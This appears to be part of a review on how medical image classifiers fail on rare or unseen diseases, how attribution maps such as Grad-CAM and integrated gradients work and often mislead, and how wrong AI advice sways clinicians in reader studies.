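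The app missed 5 of only 28 images of Merkel cell carcinoma, so its true miss rate for the disease could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 37%. The researchers picked the images by diagnosis, so the set did not have the mix of lesions that the app's customers photograph. A later version of the app may behave differently. It is unclear whether the app's training data included Merkel cell carcinoma, so the disease could have been either rare or unseen for the app.

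The team ran the same images through a second model, which was available only for research. Its five most likely answers did not include the correct diagnosis for any of the 28 Merkel cell carcinomas, so its developers may never have trained it on the disease. If so, even a doctor who read the whole list of suggestions would not have found the right one.

esanum reports that the first app's advertising claimed it could diagnose 95% of skin cancers. That figure could be accurate and still tell a patient with Merkel cell carcinoma nothing. Imagine a test on 1,000 skin cancers, of which 10 are Merkel cell carcinomas. A classifier that detects 95% of the others and misses all 10 has an overall sensitivity of 94%.

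### How a good average hides a failed subgroup

A label such as "skin cancer" covers several subtypes, and a classifier can perform well on the label as a whole while failing on one of them. If nobody has recorded the subtypes, the test results will not show the failure. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

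In one study, many of the X-rays labeled as pneumothorax (collapsed lung) showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier did much better on these images than on X-rays without a drain. Patients without drains often have not been treated yet, so the classifier did worst on the patients for whom a correct answer would be most useful.

The skin imaging challenge contains similar subgroups because medical students marked features such as pigment and crusting by hand. The 25 best algorithms recognised about 70% of melanomas overall, but only 46% of those without pigment, which they often mistook for basal cell carcinomas. Their accuracy on moles was 81% overall and 35% on moles with a crust. In one image source from Vienna, they recognised 99% of the moles and none of the melanomas. That source may have contained very few melanomas, but Combalia and colleagues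 suggest that the mix of diagnoses differed between sources. A network could then have learned that images from this source usually show moles.

Overall accuracy can also hide a classifier's failure on an entire class it was trained to recognise. *AI Failed to Detect Jaw Tumors in Radiographs* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *BMC Oral Health* of software that sorted lesions on panoramic dental X-rays into abscesses, cysts and tumours. The classifier was right on 96.4% of its training images and 71.1% of 90 test cases. It recognised 87.5% of the abscesses, 72.5% of the cysts and none of the tumours.

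These percentages fit a test set of 40 abscesses, 40 cysts and 10 tumours. The classifier would have got 35 abscesses and 29 cysts right, or 64 of 90 cases (71.1%). It must have called all ten tumours abscesses or cysts. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class the same weight, was 53.3%. A reader could have told from this figure that something was wrong, but not which class the classifier had missed.

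Yesil attributes the failure to the small number of tumours in the training data, which would make them a rare condition in the sense used here. That is plausible, but the test included only ten tumours, and a classifier that could recognise 30% of jaw tumours in general would sometimes miss ten in a row. A second network in the same study, which also outlined the lesions, located 60% of the tumours and named 30% of them correctly, so the training images did contain some usable information about tumours, even if there were too few of them for good results. Yesil also writes that such software would miss every critical malignancy, which overstates the results, since many jaw tumours are benign.

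### General-purpose models can name any disease and still be wrong

Limiting a classifier to a fixed list of diagnoses can cause confident errors, but removing the list does not eliminate them. General-purpose AI models that accept images, such as those behind chatbots, can answer with any disease name they have learned. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 AI models, some general-purpose and some specialised for medicine, on 200 radiology cases. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India developed the test.

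Each model had to name a diagnosis and rate its confidence from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earned full points if correct and lost the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of correct diagnoses, close to that of the radiologists, but another model scored higher when confidence was taken into account. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to pass to a human. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the specialised medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

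Accuracy has risen quickly since the first version of the test, in September 2025, when the best model was right about 30% of the time and radiologists 83%. Outsiders cannot check which diseases appeared in these models' training data, so RadLE 2.0 is not strictly a test of unseen conditions. But it shows that a model that can name a huge number of diseases, and is explicitly allowed to answer "I don't know", can still give confident wrong answers.

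### False alarms and false reassurance

An unseen condition can cause a false alarm or false reassurance, depending partly on what it looks like. In the skin imaging challenge, pink scars caused false alarms because the classifier had learned that pink lesions were often cancers. A Merkel cell carcinoma that looks like a benign haemangioma could cause false reassurance.

The type of error also depends on how the output is designed. A classifier that assigns every image to one of eight skin diseases will label an unfamiliar harmless lesion as a disease, because it has no "healthy" category. A chest X-ray program with a separate output for each finding can instead miss an unfamiliar disease, because all of its outputs can be negative.

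Developers can reduce missed cancers by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. If the app in Steele's test had rated every lesion as high-risk, it would have missed no Merkel cell carcinomas but been useless. A sensitivity figure for a rare cancer therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

False alarms can burden patients even if each one ends in a harmless biopsy. In 2019, a large Dutch health insurer offered 2.2 million adults free access to a skin cancer app. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, compared the insurance claims of 18,960 people who used the app with those of 56,880 who did not. According to *AI-based skin cancer detection*, a commentary on the study, users had more claims for benign lesions. The commentary puts the app's specificity at 70% to 78% in earlier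 reports, meaning it flagged 22% to 30% of harmless lesions. It also warns of the emotional and financial burden on patients, but judges the cost per additional cancer or precancer detected to be comparable to that of screening by a dermatologist. Insurance claims record a patient's condition but not whether the app was trained on it, so they cannot show how many false alarms came from unseen conditions.

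False reassurance also occurs with diseases in a classifier's training data. In the 2026 study *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, a network sorted 750 X-rays into "no tumour", "benign" and "malignant" with an accuracy of 85.2%. It labelled 77 of the 384 X-rays with tumours as "no tumour", including 16 with malignant tumours. All 77 belonged to classes in the training data, so when a classifier misses a tumour in practice, we cannot assume that unfamiliarity was the cause.

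### Has any patient come to harm?

There seems to be no published case in which investigators traced a patient's injury to a classifier's lack of training on the patient's disease. The studies of unseen and rare conditions described here could not have found one, because the researchers ran the software on stored images and the results did not affect anyone's treatment.

The evidence from actual use is reassuring but limited. The study that HealthDay reported found no adverse outcomes among patients whom skin cancer software had discharged, but it covered only 8,391 people. If one in 10,000 such patients had a cancer the software never trained on, a study of this size would have about a 43% chance of including none of them. The study can show that errors are not common, but it provides little evidence about how the software handles very uncommon cancers.

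Regulators also collect reports from manufacturers, hospitals and patients of malfunctions or injuries involving medical devices. A single well-documented case, with the image, the software's answer and the eventual diagnosis, would be enough to prove that a disease absent from the classifier's training data can lead to harm, and would give the developer an example to study. Similar reports from several hospitals could reveal a problem that no single hospital had noticed.

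An error is reported only if someone notices it and connects it to the software. A biopsy usually reveals a false alarm within weeks, but the error then looks like any other false alarm. A missed cancer may go unnoticed for months, and by then the patient may be at a different hospital whose doctors do not know that software assessed the lesion. Even if they do know, they would need the developer's list of training diseases to see that it did not include this type of cancer. If the software only advised a clinician, they would also have to work out whether the clinician would have made the same mistake without it.

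Incident reports cannot give a rate either, because they omit errors that nobody noticed, and often nobody knows how many patients with the disease the software has assessed. Ten reports about one product and none about another may only mean that more hospitals use the first, or that its users report more carefully. A lack of reports about unseen diseases is therefore weak evidence that such harm is rare. A hospital could get better evidence by comparing the software's past answers with a cancer registry, which would include patients whose missed cancers nobody had connected to the software.

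## Does an attribution map show what a decision was based on?

An attribution map, or saliency map, is a heatmap meant to show which regions of an image influenced a classifier's output. Software usually lays it over the scan or photograph, with the most influential areas in red. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of the large companies that sell chest X-ray software use localisation methods to show users where a disease is.

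When a classifier mislabels a disease it was not trained on, the attribution map can still correctly mark the region that led to the wrong label. A clinician who sees the red area covering the lesion may therefore take the label to be right, and some of the literature encourages that reading. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes explainability as essential for ensuring that predictions rest on clinically relevant patterns and not on spurious correlations. In tests, however, many maps were poor guides to what the network had learned.

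### How Grad-CAM produces a map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most widely used attribution methods. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed it for convolutional neural networks, which detect features by passing small filters over the image. In the last convolutional layer, each feature has a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the feature is present in each part of the image. The grid was 14 by 14 in two common networks of the time.

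The method has four steps.

1. Choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. For each feature map Aₖ, calculate how much the raw score y of that class would change if the number in each cell rose slightly. Average the results over all Z cells to get the feature's weight:

   αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over every row i and column j

3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and replace negative values with zero:

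   L = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ)

4. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the image and convert its values to colours.

Suppose the skin classifier has three classes (haemangioma, mole and melanoma) and relies on two features, redness and brownness, with weights of 0.5 and -0.4 for haemangioma. A photograph shows a red lump and a freckle.

| Part of the image | Redness | Brownness | Map value | Divided by the largest value |
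|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lump | 6 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| Surrounding skin | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Freckle | 0 | 5 | -2.0, replaced with 0 | 0 |

In the Grad-CAM heatmap for haemangioma, the lump is red and the rest of the image is blue. Grad-CAM keeps only the evidence in favour of the chosen class. The freckle's brown colour counts against haemangioma, so the freckle gets a zero.

The grid is coarse for medical images. On a chest X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each of the 14 columns covers about 143 pixels. Saporta and colleagues suspect this is one reason the maps match radiologists' outlines poorly.

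### Plain gradients and integrated gradients

Other methods work on the pixels directly. A plain gradient map shows how much the class score y would change if each pixel x changed slightly (the derivative ∂y/∂x). It has finer detail than Grad-CAM, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that such pixel-level maps look nearly identical for different classes. The gradient can also miss a feature that mattered. If redness raises the haemangioma score up to a point and then has no further effect, the gradient for a very red lesion is zero, even though its redness raised the score.

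Integrated gradients avoids this problem, known as saturation. It compares the image with a baseline, such as an all-black picture, that stands for the absence of any features. The method changes the baseline into the image in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. For pixel i, the attribution is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

where x is the image, b is the baseline and t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the method's most useful property, which is that the attributions of all the pixels add up to y(x) − y(b), the difference between the two scores. If a photograph has a raw score of 4 for haemangioma and the baseline has a score of 0, the method divides exactly 4 points among the pixels.

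An attribution map shows how much each pixel contributed, but not how the contributions combined. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, acknowledges that it does not address interactions between input features or the logic of the network. Suppose red colour counts towards haemangioma only if the outline is smooth. The map may highlight both the colour and the outline, but the user cannot work out that rule from the map.

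### A map exists for every class

All three methods start from a class that someone has already chosen and calculate what raises its score. None of them tests whether the class fits the image. The skin classifier can therefore produce a haemangioma map, a mole map and a melanoma map for any photograph, even one of a shoe. A Grad-CAM map is blank only if no part of the image raises the score for the chosen class.

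Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network labelled it "airliner" with more than 99.99% confidence and gave the dog and the cat probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked them correctly. They present this as evidence that the method withstands tampering, but it also means that a map can look convincing for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

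Display software often makes this worse by rescaling each map so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. Suppose a second photograph contains the features in the table at a hundredth of the strength, with the same weights. The map values for the lump and the skin fall to 0.026 and 0.001. Dividing both by the larger value gives 1.00 and 0.04, as it did for the first photograph, so the two heatmaps look the same. Softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores in a similar way.

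That lost information can be useful. In one test on everyday photographs, Selvaraju's team made a map for each of a network's top five answers and rejected any answer whose map had a highest value below a threshold. This threshold only works on maps that haven't been rescaled. Grad-CAM either located the right object or correctly rejected an absent one in 70.6% of cases, compared with 60.3% for a rival method.

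Researchers also rescale attribution maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) rescaled theirs to between -1 and 1. They noted that viewers usually cannot see that integrated gradients values add up to the model's output, and argued that rescaling would not change how people perceive the maps. That is probably true, but it also means people cannot tell from the map how strong the evidence was.

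### An unseen tumour labelled as benign

In the earlier example, the three-class network labels a Merkel cell carcinoma as a haemangioma with 93.6% confidence. The bump's red colour produced that score, so the Grad-CAM map for haemangioma highlights the bump. A doctor who checks the map correctly concludes that the answer came from the lesion and not from a ruler or a hair at the edge of the photograph.

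But a real haemangioma of the same size and colour would produce the same map, so the doctor cannot use the map to distinguish it from a carcinoma. In both cases, the map correctly shows where the evidence for the label was. The classifier's mistake was to treat a smooth red bump as a haemangioma. Integrated gradients would not reveal this mistake either, because the method would divide the carcinoma's haemangioma score among the red pixels just as accurately.

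An attribution map is more informative when it highlights the wrong part of the image. If the red area covers a ruler next to the lesion, the doctor has good reason to distrust the label. A red area over the lesion rules out only that kind of mistake, so the label could still be wrong for other reasons.

A list of the expected signs that are missing would help. The expert in Chhetri and colleagues' experiment recognised unseen conditions by noticing such missing signs. A heatmap cannot mark a sign that isn't there, although some newer OOD detectors do check for missing signs. When a chest X-ray program misses an unseen disease because all its outputs are negative, there is also no positive finding to map.

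Selvaraju and colleagues also studied maps of a network's mistakes on everyday photographs and concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Such explanations help a developer who already knows that the prediction is wrong. But a reasonable-looking map might make the wrong label more convincing to a clinician who does not yet know it is wrong. Reader studies have examined this possibility.

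### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A map is plausible if it looks right to an expert, and faithful if it reflects how the network reached its output. The map of the carcinoma can be both, even though the label is wrong. A map that marks a ruler is implausible but may be faithful. If so, it is valuable because it reveals a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

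An expert can judge plausibility by eye, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the network, such as covering part of the image and measuring how much the class score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for 2,510 photographs and compared the results with several kinds of map. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a version of the plain gradient that discards negative values. Grad-CAM was more faithful by this measure, but its agreement with the experiment was still weak.

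Another option is to keep only the parts of an image that the map ranks highest and check how well the prediction holds up. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports this test on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM and XRAI, a method that highlights whole regions instead of single pixels, produced some of the most focused heatmaps, but they scored 0.594 and 0.610, lower than the 0.683 from keeping random parts of the image. The best method, a variant of integrated gradients, scored 0.735.

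The paper recommends caution with this measure because it disagreed with the visual assessment. Caution is reasonable, since an X-ray with most of its area removed is unlike anything in the training data and may get an unreliable score. But the disagreement could also mean that the focused maps looked better than they were.

### Erasing what the network has learned

If an attribution map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing networks' weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. They used one large network for everyday photographs and smaller ones for pictures of digits and clothing.

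Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the model's layers. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomised.

Randomising the network's top layers was enough to scramble which pixels integrated gradients marked as counting for the class and which against it. But in the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, so someone judging the map by eye could have mistaken a largely random network for a trained one.

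In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise them. It got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in each picture, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

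A method that fails these tests cannot help anyone find faults in a network. Passing them proves much less, because a map can depend on the weights without representing their effect correctly. The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so according to the paper, such tests give no reason to prefer either method.

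### Tests on X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. They used four criteria:

- **Localisation.** The map should mark the diseased area.
- **Sensitivity to weights.** It should change when the researchers randomise the network.
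- **Repeatability.** A second network of the same design, trained separately, should give a similar map.
- **Reproducibility.** So should a network of a different design.

Localisation was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a map covers the diseased area and little else. A perfect map would score 1.

| What marked the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
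| Worst attribution method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the diseased areas in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average in the second row is the same picture for every patient, regardless of their X-ray. Only XRAI clearly beat it. Grad-CAM did no better than the average on pneumothorax and did worse on pneumonia.

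XRAI, however, failed the weight test in both collections, while Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation also passed, although it had failed in the 2018 study, which used different images and a different threshold for what counted as a change. None of the eight methods met all the criteria.

The maps also varied between networks trained for the same task. With XRAI, pneumothorax maps from two networks of the same design had an average similarity of 0.643, where 1 means identical. Some other methods scored much lower. The outputs of two networks trained to outline the disease had a similarity of 0.976. A hospital could therefore retrain its classifier and get the same label for a patient but a different map.

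Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group outlined them again to measure how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its maps overlapped the reference outlines 26.6% less than the second group's outlines did. Its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose.

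The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists'. Small and irregular abnormalities were generally the hardest to locate. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

A network could detect something well and still produce a poor attribution map. For support devices such as tubes, the AUROC was 0.969, but the map's hottest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

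A map can be faithful even if it overlaps poorly with the diseased area. Arun and colleagues point out that much of a chest drain, the clue to pneumothorax mentioned earlier, may lie outside the area that radiologists mark. If the network relied on the drain, a faithful map would highlight it and score badly for overlap. Saporta's team argues that the fault may lie in the network, the mapping method or both, and that localisation scores alone are not enough to tell which. Overlap with an expert's outline therefore mostly measures plausibility.

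The same study found that maps tended to be more accurate when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all ten findings. The researchers suggest that the maps may be safer to use with confident positive predictions. That advice could be misleading for diseases the classifier wasn't trained on, because it can be highly confident about those images too.

Results for bones and joints are similar. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) tested six methods on X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder that showed fractures, implants and arthritis. The localisation scores ranged from 0.438 to 0.590, compared with an average of 0.816 for radiologists. Five methods passed the weight test, including XRAI, which had failed it on chest X-rays. Again, no method met all four criteria.

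### When the output changes and the map does not

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested the link between the map and the output more directly. They made subtle changes to chest X-rays and brain scans and measured how closely changes in the map tracked changes in the prediction. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, none of the seven methods scored above 0.25 for sensitivity or 0.12 for robustness on the chest X-rays.

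The team also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without knowing how it worked internally. They altered images in a way that reduced the prototype's AUROC by 8.6% but did not change its attribution maps. A user could not have told from the maps that the software had become less accurate. Two radiologists who looked at 270 pairs of X-rays identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

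The researchers designed these changes to expose the weakness, and ordinary differences between hospitals may rarely have the same effect. But the prototype shows that a map can stay the same while the answers get worse.

### Using maps to find shortcuts

Attribution maps have exposed faults in classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training data, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

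DeGrave and colleagues used attribution maps to expose shortcuts in classifiers meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Such shortcuts can arise when images of infected patients come from one source and those of other patients from another. Any mark that identifies the source, such as lettering in a corner, then predicts the label. If the map highlights the lettering, even someone with no medical training can see that something is wrong.

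Later researchers made this a routine check. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from British hospitals and used explanation methods to look for similar shortcuts. The models did about as well as radiologists on NHS patients but poorly on patients from abroad.

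The classifiers also routinely failed on patients with other lung diseases that can resemble COVID-19. The researchers studied this in patients whose records showed whether they had another type of pneumonia. Attribution maps would have helped little, because both kinds of pneumonia affect the lungs, so a red area there would have looked right in either case. This failure is much more like failing on an unseen disease than relying on the lettering in the corner is.

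Doctors' faces and corner lettering are also easy to recognise as shortcuts once a map highlights them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts that the user does not already suspect. They trained a network to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the shortcut, the team added it to images that the network had placed in other classes, and checked that the network now placed more than 85% of them in the class linked to the shortcut.

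Attribution maps could reveal the tag or the stripes if the researchers knew which shortcut to look for and chose an image that contained it. They were less effective at revealing the blur. When the team used only images without the shortcut, as an engineer unaware of it might, the maps did not reliably distinguish the faulty networks from normal ones. Some maps also wrongly suggested that a normal network relied on a shortcut.

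A heatmap can mark a blurred background because the blur is in a specific part of the image. The same paper cites an earlier hip fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner, which affects the whole image, so a heatmap has no obvious place to mark it.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and warned some of them about possible shortcuts. None of the three kinds of explanation helped unwarned people detect the shortcuts, and attribution maps didn't help the warned people either. The only method that helped them measured how much the network depended on a concept the user had named, and it worked only for visible shortcuts. Radiologists might do better on X-rays, where they know what belongs in the image, but the study did not test this.

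*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes another way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown and suggests that some methods may be effective. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation can contain a measurable trace of a shortcut that a person would overlook. A hospital also usually has no shortcut-free version of its classifier to compare the maps with.

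### Reviews of correct answers only

In recent papers, clinicians often review a classifier's maps, but only for images it labelled correctly. In *PulmoX-Net*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort chest X-rays into nine categories and had clinicians review 100 of its Grad-CAM maps. The highlighted area at least partly matched the expected abnormality in 95% of the maps, and the average plausibility rating was 4.39 out of 5. In 9% of the maps, the clinicians noticed that the highlighted area had been drawn to image artefacts.

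All 100 maps in the review came from correctly classified images, although the network misclassified about 145 of its 1,347 test images. The review therefore cannot show whether a clinician could use the maps to catch errors, which depends on whether maps of wrong answers look worse than maps of correct ones.

Similarly, when Selvaraju's team tested whether Grad-CAM helps people recognise the better of two networks, they used only images that both had classified correctly. Saporta's main comparison with radiologists also left out the network's errors, so as not to blame the mapping methods for them. That is fair for comparing methods, but it excludes the cases in which a clinician most needs a warning.

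*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026), a review of 14 studies, found that five had judged only whether the explanations looked plausible. None had measured their effect on readers or clinical work.

The result of the missing comparison strongly affects how much a clinician can learn from a good map. PulmoX-Net is right 89% of the time. Suppose 95% of the maps for its correct answers look right. If the maps for its wrong answers look right just as often, a label whose map looks right still has an 89% chance of being correct. If only half of the maps for its wrong answers look right, that chance rises to 94%.

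Neither percentage would apply to a patient whose disease fits none of the nine categories, because the label would be wrong even if the attribution map looked good.

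## How do confident errors and attribution maps affect clinicians?

Most diagnostic software leaves the decision to a clinician, who is supposed to notice when a label is wrong. In experiments, correct advice from software usually makes clinicians more accurate, and wrong advice can make them less accurate than they are on their own. Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice, but heatmaps have given little, even when they highlighted the wrong part of the image. Researchers created the wrong advice on purpose in most of these experiments, so they are only indirect evidence of how clinicians respond when software mislabels a disease that was not in its training data.

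### Automation bias

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines automation bias as people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated decision-making systems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that people disregard information that contradicts the suggestion, and traces the idea to aviation research. For example, a doctor might accept the label "haemangioma" for a red bump because the software gave it, and ignore that the bump has doubled in size within a month, which should have led to a biopsy.

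Some clinicians reject good advice from software. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. These clinicians would be less likely to accept a wrong label for a disease missing from the software's training data, but they would also lose its help with the diseases it was trained on.

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what the clinician would have answered alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging simulation with doctors in specialist training, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the software's wrong suggestion. Some of the doctors might have made the same mistake without the software, so this count can overstate the bias.

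### Good and bad advice

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested both good and faulty advice from one network, which sorted pigmented skin lesions into seven categories. First, 302 volunteers from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnosed each lesion alone and then with some form of advice. When they saw the network's probability for each category, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

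The team then showed 155 raters some images with altered probabilities. Where the network had given the right diagnosis the highest probability, the researchers switched the numbers so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest. The original probabilities raised raters' accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, and the altered ones lowered it by a median of 6.3 points. Raters at every level of experience were susceptible to being misled.

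Tschandl and colleagues meant the altered numbers to represent faults such as using a network on images unlike its training data, so the test is a fairly close stand-in for an unseen condition. But the wrong diagnosis was random, so it might have been one that a dermatologist can easily reject, such as "melanoma" for a bright red vascular lesion. A classifier often labels an unseen disease as one that looks similar, and clinicians may find that error harder to reject.

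Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in mammography. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
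|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap probably exaggerates the harm compared with using no software, because the percentages in the middle column include any help from correct suggestions. The radiologists might have scored lower alone.

In a smaller test, the AI's false alarms swayed less experienced readers but not very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the false alarms marked harmless variations in the arteries. Of the scans on which the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers,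 the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so one or two readers could account for much of the difference.

The clinicians most harmed by wrong advice also tend to gain the most from good advice. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports that the PanDerm model raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80% on seven kinds of skin lesion. The least competent group improved by 17% and the most competent by 6%. In Tschandl's experiment, experts who were confident in their first diagnosis gained nothing. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* cites a randomised trial of AI-assisted skin cancer diagnosis in which generalists also improved more than specialists.

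False reliance persists with the newest systems. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects.

### Do explanations help clinicians notice errors?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians recognise a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

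The participants saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw heatmaps. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | -11.3 points | -9.1 points |

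With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher when participants saw the heatmaps, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval -2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps might have helped a little, but participants still did much worse than they had without any AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which should have made the bias fairly easy to spot, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. A doctor would have even less reason to doubt a heatmap that correctly marks a Merkel cell carcinoma when the model wrongly labels it "haemangioma".

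An average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose clinicians at a hospital make 1,000 judgements with heatmaps, 950 using standard predictions and 50 using biased ones. If the effects that Jabbour and colleagues measured carried over, the clinicians would make about 42 more correct judgements in the first group and about five fewer in the second than they would without the software. The hospital would record a clear improvement, even though the software had made diagnosis worse for the second group of patients.

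Explanations can also speed up agreement with wrong advice. In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the US, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with help from a fictitious program called ChestAId. It gave correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. To explain the advice, it showed some physicians a box around the suspicious area and others a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

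| Advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a real one. Physicians who saw boxes spent less time considering the advice and agreed with it more readily, whether it was right or wrong. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand, so real attribution maps, which are often less precise, might have a weaker effect.

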